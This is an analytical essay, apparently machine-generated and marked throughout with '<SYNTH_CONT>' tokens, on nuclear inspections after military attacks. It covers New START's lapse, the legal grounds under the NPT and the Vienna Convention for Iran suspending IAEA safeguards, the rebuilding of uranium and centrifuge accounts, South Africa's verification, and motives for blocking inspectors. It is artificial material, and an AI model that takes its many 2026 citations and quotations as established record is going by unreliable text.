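New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same. Washington showed no interest and said it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Two days after the expiry, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In July a Russian ambassador, Gennady Gatilov, said the United States had confirmed it was ready to put stored warheads back on its missiles quickly (Mamrov, 2026, *Гатилов*). Without inspections, Russia would struggle to find out whether the United States had done so.

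By late September the two countries had still not begun negotiating a replacement. The Kremlin's spokesman said the talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 November Putin, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set out no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026) and gave no timetable (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

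Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, proposed two days later that all three countries pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each country is already under that number, and they can count the weapons by satellite, so the pledge would need no inspectors. Doing without inspectors means the pledge would not limit warheads. Lewis presents it as a way to gain time for talks.

### Threats, attacks and replies in kind

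North Korea faced threats but no attack, and Russia was attacked by a country that was not a party to the treaty. Both governments had begun to obstruct inspectors for other reasons before the events they later complained about most. Iran had also done so before the June 2025 attacks. This is a reason to check what a state was already refusing before an attack, and to count only further losses of access as a possible effect of it.

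The two countries also wanted different things from secrecy. North Korea was weak and had no proven bomb, and it could not turn 8,000 fuel rods into weapons while inspectors watched the storage pond. Russia already had its weapons, and a suspension was enough because it could stay at or near the limits and still leave the Americans unsure whether it was complying. A weak state that wants to build something forbidden has more reason to remove inspectors completely.

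The United States could not answer North Korea in kind, because North Korea had no inspectors in the United States to expel. It could have offered to restore the oil, but that would have rewarded the expulsion. It could withhold from Russia almost exactly what Russia withheld, and it hoped this would bring Russia back into compliance, but Russia never returned. The threat of an equal reply may have discouraged Russia from going further, since Russia kept sending notices of missile launches, which help both countries avoid mistaking a test for an attack. But Russia had promised to continue those notices when it suspended the treaty, before the United States had withheld anything, and it had its own reasons to avoid such a mistake.

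## May an attacked state lawfully stop inspections?

An attacked state can lawfully end inspections by leaving the NPT, provided it gives three months' notice. Its legal case is much weaker if it stays in the treaty but refuses inspectors, as Iran has done. Most legal arguments for a pause work only if the other party to the agreement has done something wrong, and in Iran's case that party is the IAEA, which did not carry out the attack.

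### Leaving under Article X

Article X of the NPT lets a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject matter have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must give all other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and say what the events were. The treaty does not define any of these terms. *Going, Going, Gone?* (Evans, 2021), a study of Iran's possible grounds for leaving, reports that the negotiators kept them vague on purpose, and that many of them thought another member's failure to keep its promises could count as an extraordinary event.

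The words "if it decides" let the withdrawing state judge its own case. Evans finds only one limit, the general duty to act in good faith, which would rule out citing an invented threat as cover for building a bomb. The Security Council may respond to a withdrawal with sanctions, but the treaty gives it no power to declare the withdrawal invalid. The United States accepted in 2007 that this holds even when other countries find the reasons for withdrawing "frivolous or improper".

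The precedents set a low bar for withdrawal. North Korea cited military exercises and American hostility, though nobody had attacked it. The United States, Britain and Russia questioned its reasons in 1993, but no state challenged their legality in 2003. Evans thought in 2021, before anyone had bombed Iran's enrichment plants, that Iran's grounds were more defensible than those in earlier cases. Kwong (2025), in *The Implications of the Iran Nuclear Crisis Could Stretch Far Beyond Tehran*, considers Iran's case for using the withdrawal clause fairly straightforward. Iran's critics can reply that it was itself in breach of its safeguards agreement, but Article X does not deny a state in breach the right to withdraw.

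Article X allows a state to withdraw, but not to suspend inspections temporarily. The state must keep admitting inspectors during the notice period, after which its membership ends. A government that wants to keep inspectors out for a while and remain a member needs another legal ground.

### Pausing while still a member

The general rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Iran and the United States signed it but never ratified it. Even so, the International Court of Justice treats its main rules on ending and suspending treaties as largely customary law, which binds states that haven't ratified the convention.

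Under Article 60, a member of a multilateral treaty that is specially affected by another member's material breach can suspend the treaty between the two of them. A material breach is a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. Iran would have difficulty using this rule. Israel never joined the NPT, so it can't breach it. The United States did join, but no article of the NPT forbids bombing a nuclear plant, so Iran would have to argue that the raid violated Iran's right under the treaty to peaceful nuclear energy. Even if that argument succeeded, Iran could suspend its duties only towards the United States, and it cannot refuse an inspection to one member alone because IAEA inspectors work for all the members.

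Article 60 has a wider rule for treaties in which one member's breach radically changes every other member's position. Any innocent member may then suspend the whole treaty for itself. Disarmament treaties are the usual example, since a state that has given up a weapon is in a very different position if its neighbour secretly builds one. But the rule still requires a breach of the treaty.

The safeguards agreement is a separate contract between Iran and the IAEA, so Iran would have to show a material breach by the agency. If the agency had passed secrets to the states that bombed Iran, that might qualify. Inspectors did briefly take a few pages about Fordow to Vienna, but that is almost certainly not a material breach.

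Article 60 is much easier to use when the accused state is also the treaty partner. In early 2019 the United States and then Russia suspended the INF Treaty, their 1987 ban on ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Aljahni (2020) assessed both suspensions under that treaty and the Vienna Convention. Whether or not the suspensions were lawful, each government was suspending obligations it owed to the country it accused.

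Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances and needs no wrongdoer, so it doesn't matter that the attacker and the inspector are different parties. But the state must show that:

- the parties did not foresee the change,
- the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and
- the change radically transforms the duties still to be performed.

Iran could say that it accepted inspections in 1974 on the understanding that nobody would bomb what it declared. This is hard to sustain because Iran stayed in the treaty and kept its safeguards agreement when Iraq repeatedly bombed the unfinished Bushehr plant in the 1980s. The kind of work Iran must do has also not changed much, although counting uranium is more dangerous in a bombed tunnel than in a store.

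Countermeasures are steps that would normally be illegal, which an injured state takes to make a wrongdoer stop or repair the harm. They must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. Suspending inspections could meet both conditions, but a state may aim countermeasures only at the wrongdoer. Iran owes inspections to the IAEA and, through the NPT, to about 190 countries, almost none of which attacked it. When the United States stopped sending Russia data under New START in 2023, it called this a countermeasure. The term fit better in that case because the United States owed the data only to Russia.

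Necessity is probably the best argument for an attacked state, because it can excuse a breach even when the other party did nothing wrong. The state must show that the breach was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The breach must not seriously harm an essential interest of those to whom the state owed the duty, and the state must not have contributed to the danger.

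In the leading case, Hungary abandoned its part of a Danube dam project agreed with Czechoslovakia and pleaded environmental necessity, among other grounds. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled against Hungary, finding that it had not shown an imminent danger. The court added that necessity does not end a treaty and excuses a state from performing it only while the danger lasts.

The danger to Iran was far more imminent than the danger to Hungary, but "the only way" is a hard test to meet. According to its September 2025 report, the IAEA offered that August to discuss new inspection methods that took Iran's security concerns into account. Necessity might excuse Iran for keeping the location of its surviving uranium secret while another raid looked likely, but it seems unlikely to excuse refusing access to an undamaged laboratory in Tehran. The other conditions are also difficult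 for Iran, since its neighbours have a serious interest in knowing where the uranium is, and its critics would say that its own secrecy helped bring on the attack.

On the usual modern view, war does not automatically suspend treaties, but a state defending itself may suspend a treaty that is incompatible with its self-defence. Iran could also use this argument, but again it would cover only the inspections that actually put its defence at risk.

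### "Under any circumstances"

The IAEA told Iran on 15 August 2025 that the safeguards agreement could not be suspended under any circumstances, and it repeated this in June 2026. According to Kwong, Iranian officials maintain that their July 2025 law breaks no obligation because it suspends the agreement without terminating it. But the agreement has no clause that lets the inspected state pause inspections.

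In a letter of 2 February 2026, Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" and said they would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations". According to the IAEA's report of that month, Grossi replied that cooperation could not wait for the threats to end, basing this on Article 3 of the agreement, which requires Iran and the agency to cooperate to carry out safeguards.

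In the passages the IAEA quoted from its letter, Iran does not name a legal ground. "Essential security" sounds like necessity, and "materially impracticable" sounds like force majeure, which excuses a state when an outside event prevents it from performing an obligation. But force majeure requires performance to be impossible, not just impracticable.

An article in Iran Daily, an Iranian newspaper, argues instead that the model for these agreements "presupposes normal conditions, not wartime conditions". The agreement does not mention war. But as the piece acknowledges, Article 68 requires a special report without delay when an unusual incident may have led to a loss of nuclear material, and a bombing is such an incident, whoever caused it.

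Iran's mission to the UN has also said that the agency suspended its own inspections and withdrew its staff, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet. That is true, but when inspectors leave for their own safety, the host state must still send reports and let them back in once they are ready to return.

"Under any circumstances" is too broad as a statement of general law. Iran could probably suspend the agreement if the IAEA seriously breached it. A successful plea of necessity would excuse Iran for not carrying out part of the agreement, but the agreement would remain in force. On the known facts, the agency is right that Iran has no general right to suspend, though Iran may have a partial excuse. No court or tribunal has ruled on the question.

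### The rules on attacking nuclear sites

The IAEA's General Conference, in which all its members vote, adopted resolutions in 1985 and 1990 on armed attacks against nuclear facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes". The resolutions describe any such attack, or threat of one, as a violation of the UN Charter, international law and the agency's Statute. In 2009 the members unanimously adopted a further decision against such attacks, with American, British and French support, according to TRT World's *After suspending cooperation with IAEA, what's next for Iran*.

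These IAEA resolutions are not binding by themselves, because the Statute only lets the General Conference discuss and recommend on such matters. They are evidence of what governments thought the law already was. The binding rule is the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, which has an exception for self-defence. A petition by international lawyers on the Völkerrechtsblog, a law blog, cites the resolutions alongside treaties and judgments of the International Court of Justice. Under the resolutions, an attacker could still argue that a plant was not devoted to peaceful purposes, which is easier to argue about a plant that enriches uranium to 60 per cent than about a power reactor.

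After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid and said Iraq was entitled to redress, but it imposed no sanctions on Israel. When Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, the United States could veto any Council resolution condemning the attacks.

One objection is that the rules bind the inspected state more firmly than its attacker. Iran has a detailed agreement, inspectors who check its compliance, and a board that can find a breach and report it to the Council. No comparable body checks whether other countries keep their promise not to bomb. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, noted that the United States is a depositary of the NPT, one of the governments that keep its official text and records, and argued that the US role in the war casts doubt on whether the treaty can last. After the September 2026 referral,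 Iran's first vice president, Mohammad Reza Aref, called the board's decision "the epitome of double standards", Rudaw reported.

The complaint about unequal treatment is fair, but it doesn't give Iran a legal ground for refusing inspectors. The ban on attacking and the duty to admit inspectors come from different legal instruments, and neither depends on the other. The complaint is a good reason for a government to ask for better terms before signing the next agreement.

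### What remains after withdrawal

If Iran withdrew from the NPT, its safeguards agreement would lapse once the notice period ended, and the IAEA would lose most of its legal right to inspect. Some older agreements could come back into effect, but they cover only particular foreign-supplied equipment.

A state that leaves the treaty is still responsible for breaches it committed as a member, as the Security Council affirmed in resolution 1887 of 2009. For Iran, those would include the failures to cooperate that the board found in June 2025. This responsibility is hard to enforce because no court automatically has jurisdiction. In 2009 the Council also demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal and return to the treaty, but North Korea never returned. Evans reads the demand that it return as an implicit admission that it had left.

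Ford, a former American assistant secretary of state, writes that governments have struggled ever since with the prospect of further withdrawals. Most proposals try to tie safeguards to something other than treaty membership. Resolution 1887 urged exporters to sell nuclear equipment only to buyers who agree that safeguards on it will continue if their agreement with the IAEA ends, and encouraged exporters to reserve a right to take the equipment back. These conditions could work for a reactor with a foreign supplier, such as Bushehr, but would do little about Natanz and Fordow, whose centrifuges Iran built itself, partly from designs bought on the black market.

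Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, proposed a more ambitious solution. The Security Council would decide in advance that if a state left the NPT after the IAEA had found it in breach, its existing nuclear material and facilities would stay under safeguards permanently. Deciding early would help because no permanent member would yet have a friendly state to protect. The Council has not adopted such a rule. The older UN resolutions on Iran that were restored in September 2025 would have a similar effect, because they order Iran to cooperate with inspectors whether or not it is in the NPT. However, Iran denies that they are in force.

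### What a new agreement could say

The drafters of any future verification agreement, including one on AI data centers, will have to decide what happens to inspections after an attack. They can say nothing, allow a limited suspension, or require inspections to continue.

An agreement that doesn't address whether an attacked state may stop inspections is the easiest to negotiate, since nobody has to discuss bombing during the talks. The general law then applies, and its effect depends on who does the inspecting. Suppose two AI powers monitor each other's data centers directly and one bombs the other's. If their agreement forbids such attacks, the victim has a good case for suspending it, because the attacker is its treaty partner. If an international agency does the monitoring, the victim is in much the same position as Iran. A government that expects an attack might therefore prefer direct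 monitoring, while one that mainly wants the inspections to last has a legal reason to prefer an agency.

Requiring an attacked state to continue inspections is the clearest rule, because any refusal is plainly a breach. But the IAEA has insisted on this duty since the summer of 2025 without getting into a single bombed facility. States would be more likely to accept the duty if the agreement also restrained the attacker, for example by banning attacks on declared sites and denying an attacking state access to inspectors' findings. India and Pakistan have had a simple ban on attacks in force since 1991. They promise not to attack each other's nuclear installations and exchange lists of those installations every January, but neither inspects the other to verify the lists.

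A limited suspension clause would let the attacked state stop some kinds of access for a fixed time. For example, it might close a damaged building to visitors for 60 days while written reports and inspections elsewhere continued. Iran's law lacks such limits. It makes cooperation depend on assurances, and according to RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, it is unclear who is supposed to give them. A clause would need to name who decides that the danger has passed, and that decision should not rest with the attacked state alone.

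For AI, the hardest part of the clause to draft would be the trigger for suspending inspections. An air raid is obvious, but sabotage of a data center's cooling or software may look like an ordinary fault for weeks, and a government that wanted to hide something could report a fault as sabotage. The clause could require evidence within a few days and end the suspension automatically if none came, but a state that had really been attacked might then have to readmit inspectors before it had worked out what happened. A limited clause is still probably the best of these options, because a government under attack is likely to restrict access whatever it has signed, and the clause would at least commit it in advance to keeping specified access open.

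## How is continuity of knowledge lost and rebuilt?

Inspectors who return to an attacked state can count its uranium again, but they can't recover everything they knew before, because they didn't see what happened while they were away. In September 2025 the IAEA wrote that its loss of continuity of knowledge about Iran's enriched uranium "urgently needs to be addressed" (Institute for Science and International Security, 2025). But the IAEA (2025) said that it would not be able to restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran had made.

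### From one count to the next

Nuclear accounting resembles stocktaking in a shop. The operator and the inspectors agree on an area, such as a plant or a storage site, where they can measure everything that goes in or out. The operator measures the starting inventory, inspectors check the result, and the operator then records every transfer. Seals and cameras protect containers that inspectors have already measured, so they don't have to measure them again at each visit. About once a year, the operator takes a new physical inventory, which inspectors also check.

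The records predict how much material the area should contain. The difference between that prediction and the new inventory is called material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a store starts the year with 300 kg of uranium, receives 150 kg and ships 100 kg. It should then contain 350 kg. If the operator finds 349 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for.

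Whether that kilogram matters depends on the kind of facility. If the uranium is in numbered, sealed cylinders, the difference should be zero, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, and anything else needs an explanation. A plant that processes gas or powder will nearly always show a small difference, because measurements are imperfect and some uranium sticks inside pipes and machines. Operators mostly have to estimate this residue and may not recover all of it until they dismantle the plant. Inspectors therefore check whether measurement error could explain the difference. A state that wanted to steal uranium slowly would try to keep each theft within that error.

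Continuity of knowledge can survive some damage. Where material is hard to measure again, the agency normally uses two kinds of protection, so that inspectors lose little if, for example, a camera fails but the seals are intact. A broken seal does not prove that anyone took anything. To find out, the agency measures the material again, which it can do if the containers are still where it left them. After an air raid they may not be, and the same explosion may have destroyed the seals, the cameras and the plant's own records.

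### How much would have to be missing?

The IAEA's benchmark for one bomb, which it calls a "significant quantity", is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20 per cent or more). This figure allows for losses during manufacture. For less enriched uranium, the significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235.

The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon. It estimates one to three weeks for pure compounds of highly enriched uranium and three to twelve months for less enriched uranium, assuming the state already has the necessary plants and has tested the process. The short time for highly enriched uranium is partly why the agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of it within a month. Iran might need longer than three weeks because the bombing hit its uranium conversion plant at Isfahan, but the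 agency can't get in to see what still works.

Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent contained about 264.5 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. If inspectors found 90 per cent of the stock, the missing tenth would still contain about 26.5 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than one significant quantity, so they could not rule out that Iran had kept enough for a bomb.

The opening figure was much more reliable, because the IAEA had verified all but 8 kg of it. Those 8 kg, which the agency had estimated, contain 4.8 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity. Even if the estimate were completely wrong, the error would be far less than a bomb's worth. The agency therefore has a good baseline for this uranium as of 13 June 2025, and nearly all of its uncertainty concerns what happened afterwards.

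### Why one later count may not be enough

If Iran opened every storage site and inspectors found all the cylinders with their seals intact, that would largely settle what had happened to the uranium enriched to 60 per cent, but a shortfall would be much harder to interpret.

Iran may have moved some of its highly enriched uranium. When it was building the Isfahan tunnels two decades ago, it declared them as a possible place to store nuclear material during military strikes, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. The IAEA's records assigned the highly enriched uranium there to four separate facilities at Isfahan, so inspectors would have to check four accounts. If they found 400 kg in the tunnels, they could not tell from that count whether the other 41 kg was under rubble at Fordow or in an undeclared workshop.

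Bombing also makes uranium harder to measure. Iran kept this stock as uranium hexafluoride, a compound that operators store in steel cylinders and that reacts with moisture in the air if a cylinder breaks. Inspectors can weigh an intact cylinder and measure its enrichment, but they would have to collect spilled uranium from soil and broken concrete. The IAEA publishes the measurement error it expects at different kinds of facility. Applying those percentages to Iran's 264.5 kg of uranium-235 gives a rough idea of the difference:

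| Type of facility | Expected error (one standard deviation) | Error on 264.5 kg of uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plant | 0.2% | 0.5 kg |
| Scrap store | 4% | 10.6 kg |
| Waste store | 25% | 66 kg |

If all the uranium had become waste, an honest and careful count could easily be wrong by more than two significant quantities. These percentages are for orderly stores, and a bombed hall would probably be worse. But the error depends on how much uranium has spilled. If only a tenth had spilled and inspectors could find it, the waste-store figure would give an error of about 7 kg, well below a significant quantity.

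A state can also blame the strike for losses it did not suffer. Safeguards accounts have an entry for accidental loss, which covers material that an operator has lost inadvertently and cannot retrieve. After a raid, a state could hide 50 kg of nuclear material, record it as destroyed and point to a real crater as evidence. The attacking government would find it hard to object if it had announced that it had destroyed the programme. The state might also be telling the truth but be unable to prove it, as Iraq was after it secretly destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991.

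Inspectors would also need to count the less enriched uranium. Suppose a state removes 42 kg of 60 per cent uranium, about one significant quantity, and then enriches more to replace it. Inspectors who counted only the 60 per cent stock would find nothing missing. But making the replacement would use about 800 kg of 5 per cent uranium, if the waste were left at 2 per cent. Iran had about 6,024 kg enriched to up to 5 per cent in June 2025, so a full count would show that more than an eighth of it was gone. Replacing the removed uranium requires working centrifuges, and Iran says it has stopped enriching.

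### Centrifuges that nobody counted

Inspectors can count the centrifuges they are shown, but they can't work out how many should exist. They would need to know how many Iran has added, and they don't because they have not been able to enter its centrifuge workshops since February 2021.

Inspectors met this problem at Fordow even before the war. Reuters' *Any Trump deal with Iran must tackle nuclear watchdog’s blind spots* describes them watching trucks bring in advanced IR-6 centrifuges. Iran had told the agency it would install hundreds more, but an official familiar with the work said the inspectors had no idea where the machines had come from. They could count the centrifuges in the hall but could not tell how many others the same workshop had made and sent elsewhere.

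If Iran still has the camera recordings it kept after February 2021 and hands them over, the agency may be able to reconstruct part of the production history up to June 2022, when Iran removed the cameras. The recordings would not cover a six-month gap at the Karaj workshop. A press report during that gap said there was no evidence that Iran was diverting centrifuges from Karaj. But the Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* warned that if the agency could not reconstruct the workshop's history, speculation about secret work could itself undermine a new agreement.

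No recordings exist from June 2022 until May 2023, when the agency put cameras back in the Isfahan workshops that make two centrifuge parts, rotor tubes and bellows. Iran kept the recordings from those cameras too, and they may not have survived the war. Where recordings are missing, purchase orders, workshop logs and stocks of raw material could help the agency estimate the maximum number of centrifuges Iran could have built, but Iranian officials wrote those records while no inspector was checking them. Inspectors counting AI chips would have the same difficulty if nobody had checked how many the factories had made. The bombing made the centrifuges harder to count, because Iran could now say that missing machines were in a building that was hit.

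The two gaps make each other more serious. A state that had hidden 42 kg of 60 per cent uranium would still want centrifuges to enrich it to weapons grade, and the more machines it had hidden, the faster it could do so. An agency that could account for all the uranium would have much less reason to worry about a few hundred missing machines.

### Rebuilding a baseline

According to The Jerusalem Post, diplomats have expected for years that any new nuclear deal with Iran would call for the IAEA to draw up a full baseline, filling as many gaps as it can. The agency's August 2025 proposals suggest where it would start. According to its September 2025 report, it asked Iran for special reports on the highly enriched and less enriched uranium at the damaged facilities, and for updated design information. A useful report would list each container, its location and its condition. Iran could lie,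 but its claims would then be specific enough for inspectors to disprove.

Inspectors can put seals on material they cannot yet measure, which the agency calls "freezing" it. They might seal the entrance to a tunnel while engineers make the inside safe. This would stop the gap in their knowledge from growing, but it would not show what had left the tunnel earlier.

Inspectors would next check the buildings, comparing each damaged plant with the design information they already had and with their list of the equipment it needs to operate. If a heavy piece of equipment is missing and left no wreckage, someone probably removed it. The new enrichment plant at Isfahan would be harder to check, because inspectors have no earlier visit to compare it with.

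Inspectors would next measure the uranium. For intact cylinders, they would check identification numbers and seals, weigh the contents and take samples. Comparing these with any samples taken from the same cylinders before the war would help them detect a substitution. In wrecked halls, they would have to recover what they could and swipe the surfaces around it. Swipes can show that uranium of a particular enrichment was there, but not how many kilograms. Bombing also scatters particles, and boots and vehicles carry them further, so a particle in an unexpected place is weaker evidence than it was before the war. The absence of particles could be stronger evidence. If Iran reported that a large amount of 60 per cent uranium had burst from its cylinders in one hall, inspectors would expect to find plenty of it there, and finding none would cast doubt on the report.

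Old production records help show whether the quantities make sense, because the uranium-235 that goes into an enrichment plant has to come out in the product or the waste, apart from what stays in the machines. Interviews can fill in what the records omit, such as who moved a container and on whose orders. Inspectors would want to question several people separately, since a government can coach its staff. Israel killed a number of senior Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, so some witnesses may be dead.

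Forensic work is better at showing that a state's account of its nuclear history is false than at establishing what happened. Samples taken in North Korea showed that its plutonium declaration was wrong, but not how much plutonium it had left out. At Syria's bombed reactor site, inspectors found a significant number of uranium particles but could not determine from them how much uranium the government had.

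### South Africa's cooperation

South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991 and signed its safeguards agreement that September. Four days later, the IAEA's General Conference asked the agency to verify that South Africa's inventory was complete. Inspectors had to both check that the declared material was there and look for anything the government had left out. PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a training series from an American government laboratory, describes this work as "constructing a nuclear history". Much of South Africa's enrichment had taken place without inspectors, so the agency could not simply update an old baseline.

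von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos (1995), in *Nuclear verification in South Africa*, describe how they went about it. A team of senior inspectors first went in November 1991. Over several months they compared South Africa's declaration with operating and accounting records from the years when the plants were running, and analysed the material itself. The work took a lot of staff time, because South Africa had an extensive nuclear industry. It also depended on the government opening closed plants and old archives.

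Records like these have limits even if everyone is honest. An enrichment plant might leave 100 tonnes of waste uranium over its lifetime. If the operators' average figure for uranium-235 in that waste were wrong by just 0.03 percentage points, the balance would be out by 30 kg of uranium-235, more than a significant quantity, even if nothing had been stolen.

South Africa did not at first tell the inspectors that it had built nuclear weapons. The NPT required it to account for its nuclear material and facilities, but not to reveal past weapons work. Waldo Stumpf, who ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, said the government had feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. Inspectors began to suspect a weapons programme soon after they arrived. On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa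 had built a small nuclear arsenal and then destroyed it.

The IAEA's task now included assessing the former weapons programme, and it added nuclear weapons specialists to its team. South Africa invited the agency to every site connected with the programme, according to *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023). In September 1993, 22 months after the first inspection, the IAEA reported that the amount of highly enriched uranium South Africa had declared was consistent with what its enrichment plant could have produced, allowing for the usual uncertainty in such data. This was a strong result but did not prove that every kilogram was there. The agency accepted it partly because South Africa had let inspectors go where they asked and had helped them check its account.

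Iran's case would be easier than South Africa's in one respect, because inspectors had measured nearly all of its uranium enriched to 60 per cent before the war. They would have to reconstruct about a year and a half of that stock's history rather than the whole life of an enrichment programme. In most other respects South Africa's case was easier. Nobody had bombed its plants, it had ended its weapons programme by choice, and it did not expect inspectors' findings to be used to plan an air raid.

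If Iran cooperated fully, the agency could probably account for the uranium in intact cylinders to within about a kilogram. For spilled uranium, it could estimate a range, which might be wider than one significant quantity. It could not establish exactly how many centrifuges Iran had built since 2022. Frequent visits to workshops and undeclared sites under the Additional Protocol could gradually make the agency more confident that Iran had no large hidden stock of centrifuges, but this would take years, and Iran would have to keep the sites open throughout.

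## Why would an attacked state prefer not to be seen?

Inspectors can rebuild their knowledge of a bombed programme only if the attacked government helps them, and that government may have good reasons not to. It may want to stop the attacker from finding what survived or learning how well the strike worked. It may also want to trade access for something, or to punish inspectors it thinks took the attacker's side. Fear of another strike is the reason an attack creates most directly. That fear partly explains Iraq's refusals after 1998 and Iran's after 2025, but it doesn't explain why North Korea and Russia shut inspectors out.

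### Four motives

A government that expects more attacks will want to keep inspectors away from anything that could still be a target. Eslami, Iran's nuclear chief, has suggested that inspectors' information guided the first strikes in June 2025. According to Iran International's *Iran says strikes on nuclear sites undermined UN watchdog's credibility* (2025), he said that November that the first site hit was a plant making fuel plates for the Tehran Research Reactor, and that only the IAEA had information about it. That last claim is hard to believe, since the people who built and ran the plant also knew where it was.

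An attacked state may also want to hide the damage, because an attacker who finds out that it missed may come back. Two days after the June 2025 war, Iran's foreign minister, Araghchi, admitted "serious harm" to the nuclear sites but said that inspectors who wanted to see them were "trying to assess the extent of the damage" (Iran International's *Araghchi says attacks dealt blow to nuclear facilities* (2025)). The attackers did have something to learn, since the first American, Israeli and IAEA assessments of the damage differed (*Disruption or Dismantlement*, from the Washington think tank CSIS).

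An attacked state can also use access as a bargaining chip. When Grossi said in 2026 that inspections would go ahead, an Iranian deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, replied that Iran would decide such matters only in a final agreement and in return for an end to all sanctions, according to WNYC's *U.N. nuclear chief says inspectors will visit Iran*. That July, the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, said the law allowed access to bombed sites "under no circumstances", Israel National News reported. He may have meant it, but he had led Iran's delegation at the talks and may have been seeking larger concessions.

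Finally, a government may want to punish the inspectorate. Araghchi called Grossi's failure to speak out against the strikes an "astounding betrayal of his duties", according to Naharnet's *Iran says IAEA chief request to visit bombed sites suggests 'malign intent'*. In November 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, still complained that the agency's reports were one-sided and did not name the attacks as the main cause of the disruption (Xinhua, *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances*, 2026).

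Governments tend to give all these reasons at once, so what they refuse and what changes their minds are better evidence of their motives than what they say.

| Motive | What the state would refuse | What should reopen access |
|---|---|---|
| Denying targets | Anything that shows where surviving material and equipment are | A lower risk of attack, or a way to keep findings from the attacker |
| Hiding the damage | Visits to struck sites, even empty ones | Time, as the attacker finds out in other ways |
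| Bargaining | Whatever the other side most wants to see | Payment, even if the danger remains |
| Punishment | The inspectorate's staff everywhere, including at harmless sites | A condemnation of the attack, or a different inspectorate |

Iran's demands don't show which motive matters most. According to the Stimson Center, Araghchi wanted full sanctions relief, reform of the IAEA and a Security Council condemnation of attacks on nuclear facilities, and Iran's minimum demand was a guarantee against further strikes.

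Iran let the IAEA into its undamaged sites in the autumn of 2025, which counts against punishing the agency as its main motive. Punishment does seem to explain the timing of some steps, such as ending the Cairo agreement on the day of a board vote critical of Iran. Bargaining is harder to rule out, because the draft arrangement that Iran sent the agency in August 2025 included, according to the IAEA, several elements that went beyond the agency's inspection duties.

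One offer might show whether Iran is withholding its overdue report from the IAEA out of fear for its uranium or to win concessions. The IAEA's board could stop asking its director general to report where the uranium is, and the agency could promise to keep the locations from the United States and every other member. If Iran then sent the report, fear was probably the obstacle. If it still refused, either it did not trust the promise or it wanted concessions.

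### Transparency against security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why the fear of inspectors is so hard to remove. In their model, a host state could secretly build a weapon, and a rival wants to be sure that it isn't. Monitoring must be good enough at catching cheating to deter the host, but it must not reveal so much that the rival would do better to attack than to keep the agreement. No agreement will hold if reassuring the rival takes more monitoring than the host can safely allow.

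Suppose, for illustration, that the rival needs a 60 per cent chance of detecting secret work each year, and the host can safely allow monitoring that gives up to 70 per cent. Both would accept any level in that range. After an attack, the rival may want 80 per cent because it has lost track of what the host owns, while the host may now consider anything above 50 per cent dangerous. No level of monitoring would then be acceptable to both, even if neither government wants a bomb or a war.

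How much a state risks by admitting inspectors depends on what they would see besides what they came to check. Between the world wars, governments limited battleships without inspections because spies and newspapers could count the ships. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors, and Britain refused to admit them, partly because they would have found that its stocks of war material were dangerously low. In Iraq, inspectors searching for hidden weapons work could also learn how Saddam Hussein was protected, at a time when the United States was trying to overthrow him.

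Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam obstructed inspectors to protect himself rather than to bluff Iran. They go too far when they write that without the danger to himself, he would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. Iraq was hiding weapons documents until 1995. Their argument fits the later refusals better, especially those over Saddam's palaces.

Technology can reduce how much inspections reveal. American and Soviet negotiators in the 1980s first considered inspecting any missile site at any time, but both governments decided that this would expose too much. The INF Treaty of 1987 instead used a sensor at a missile factory, which could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

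The host needs a promise that nobody will use the findings to attack it. A rival can't easily make such a promise believable, and a bombing makes it even harder to believe. Iran had declared all three sites that the United States struck in June 2025, and they were under IAEA safeguards, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*. An independent inspectorate could in principle solve the problem by telling the rival only whether the host was complying. But the host would have to believe that the rival had not infiltrated the inspectorate, as the United States infiltrated UNSCOM in Iraq.

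In the model, a state may also have a less sympathetic reason to expel inspectors. If it has decided to break an agreement, it may do better to expel them first, because its rival could otherwise use the inspectors' knowledge to retaliate.

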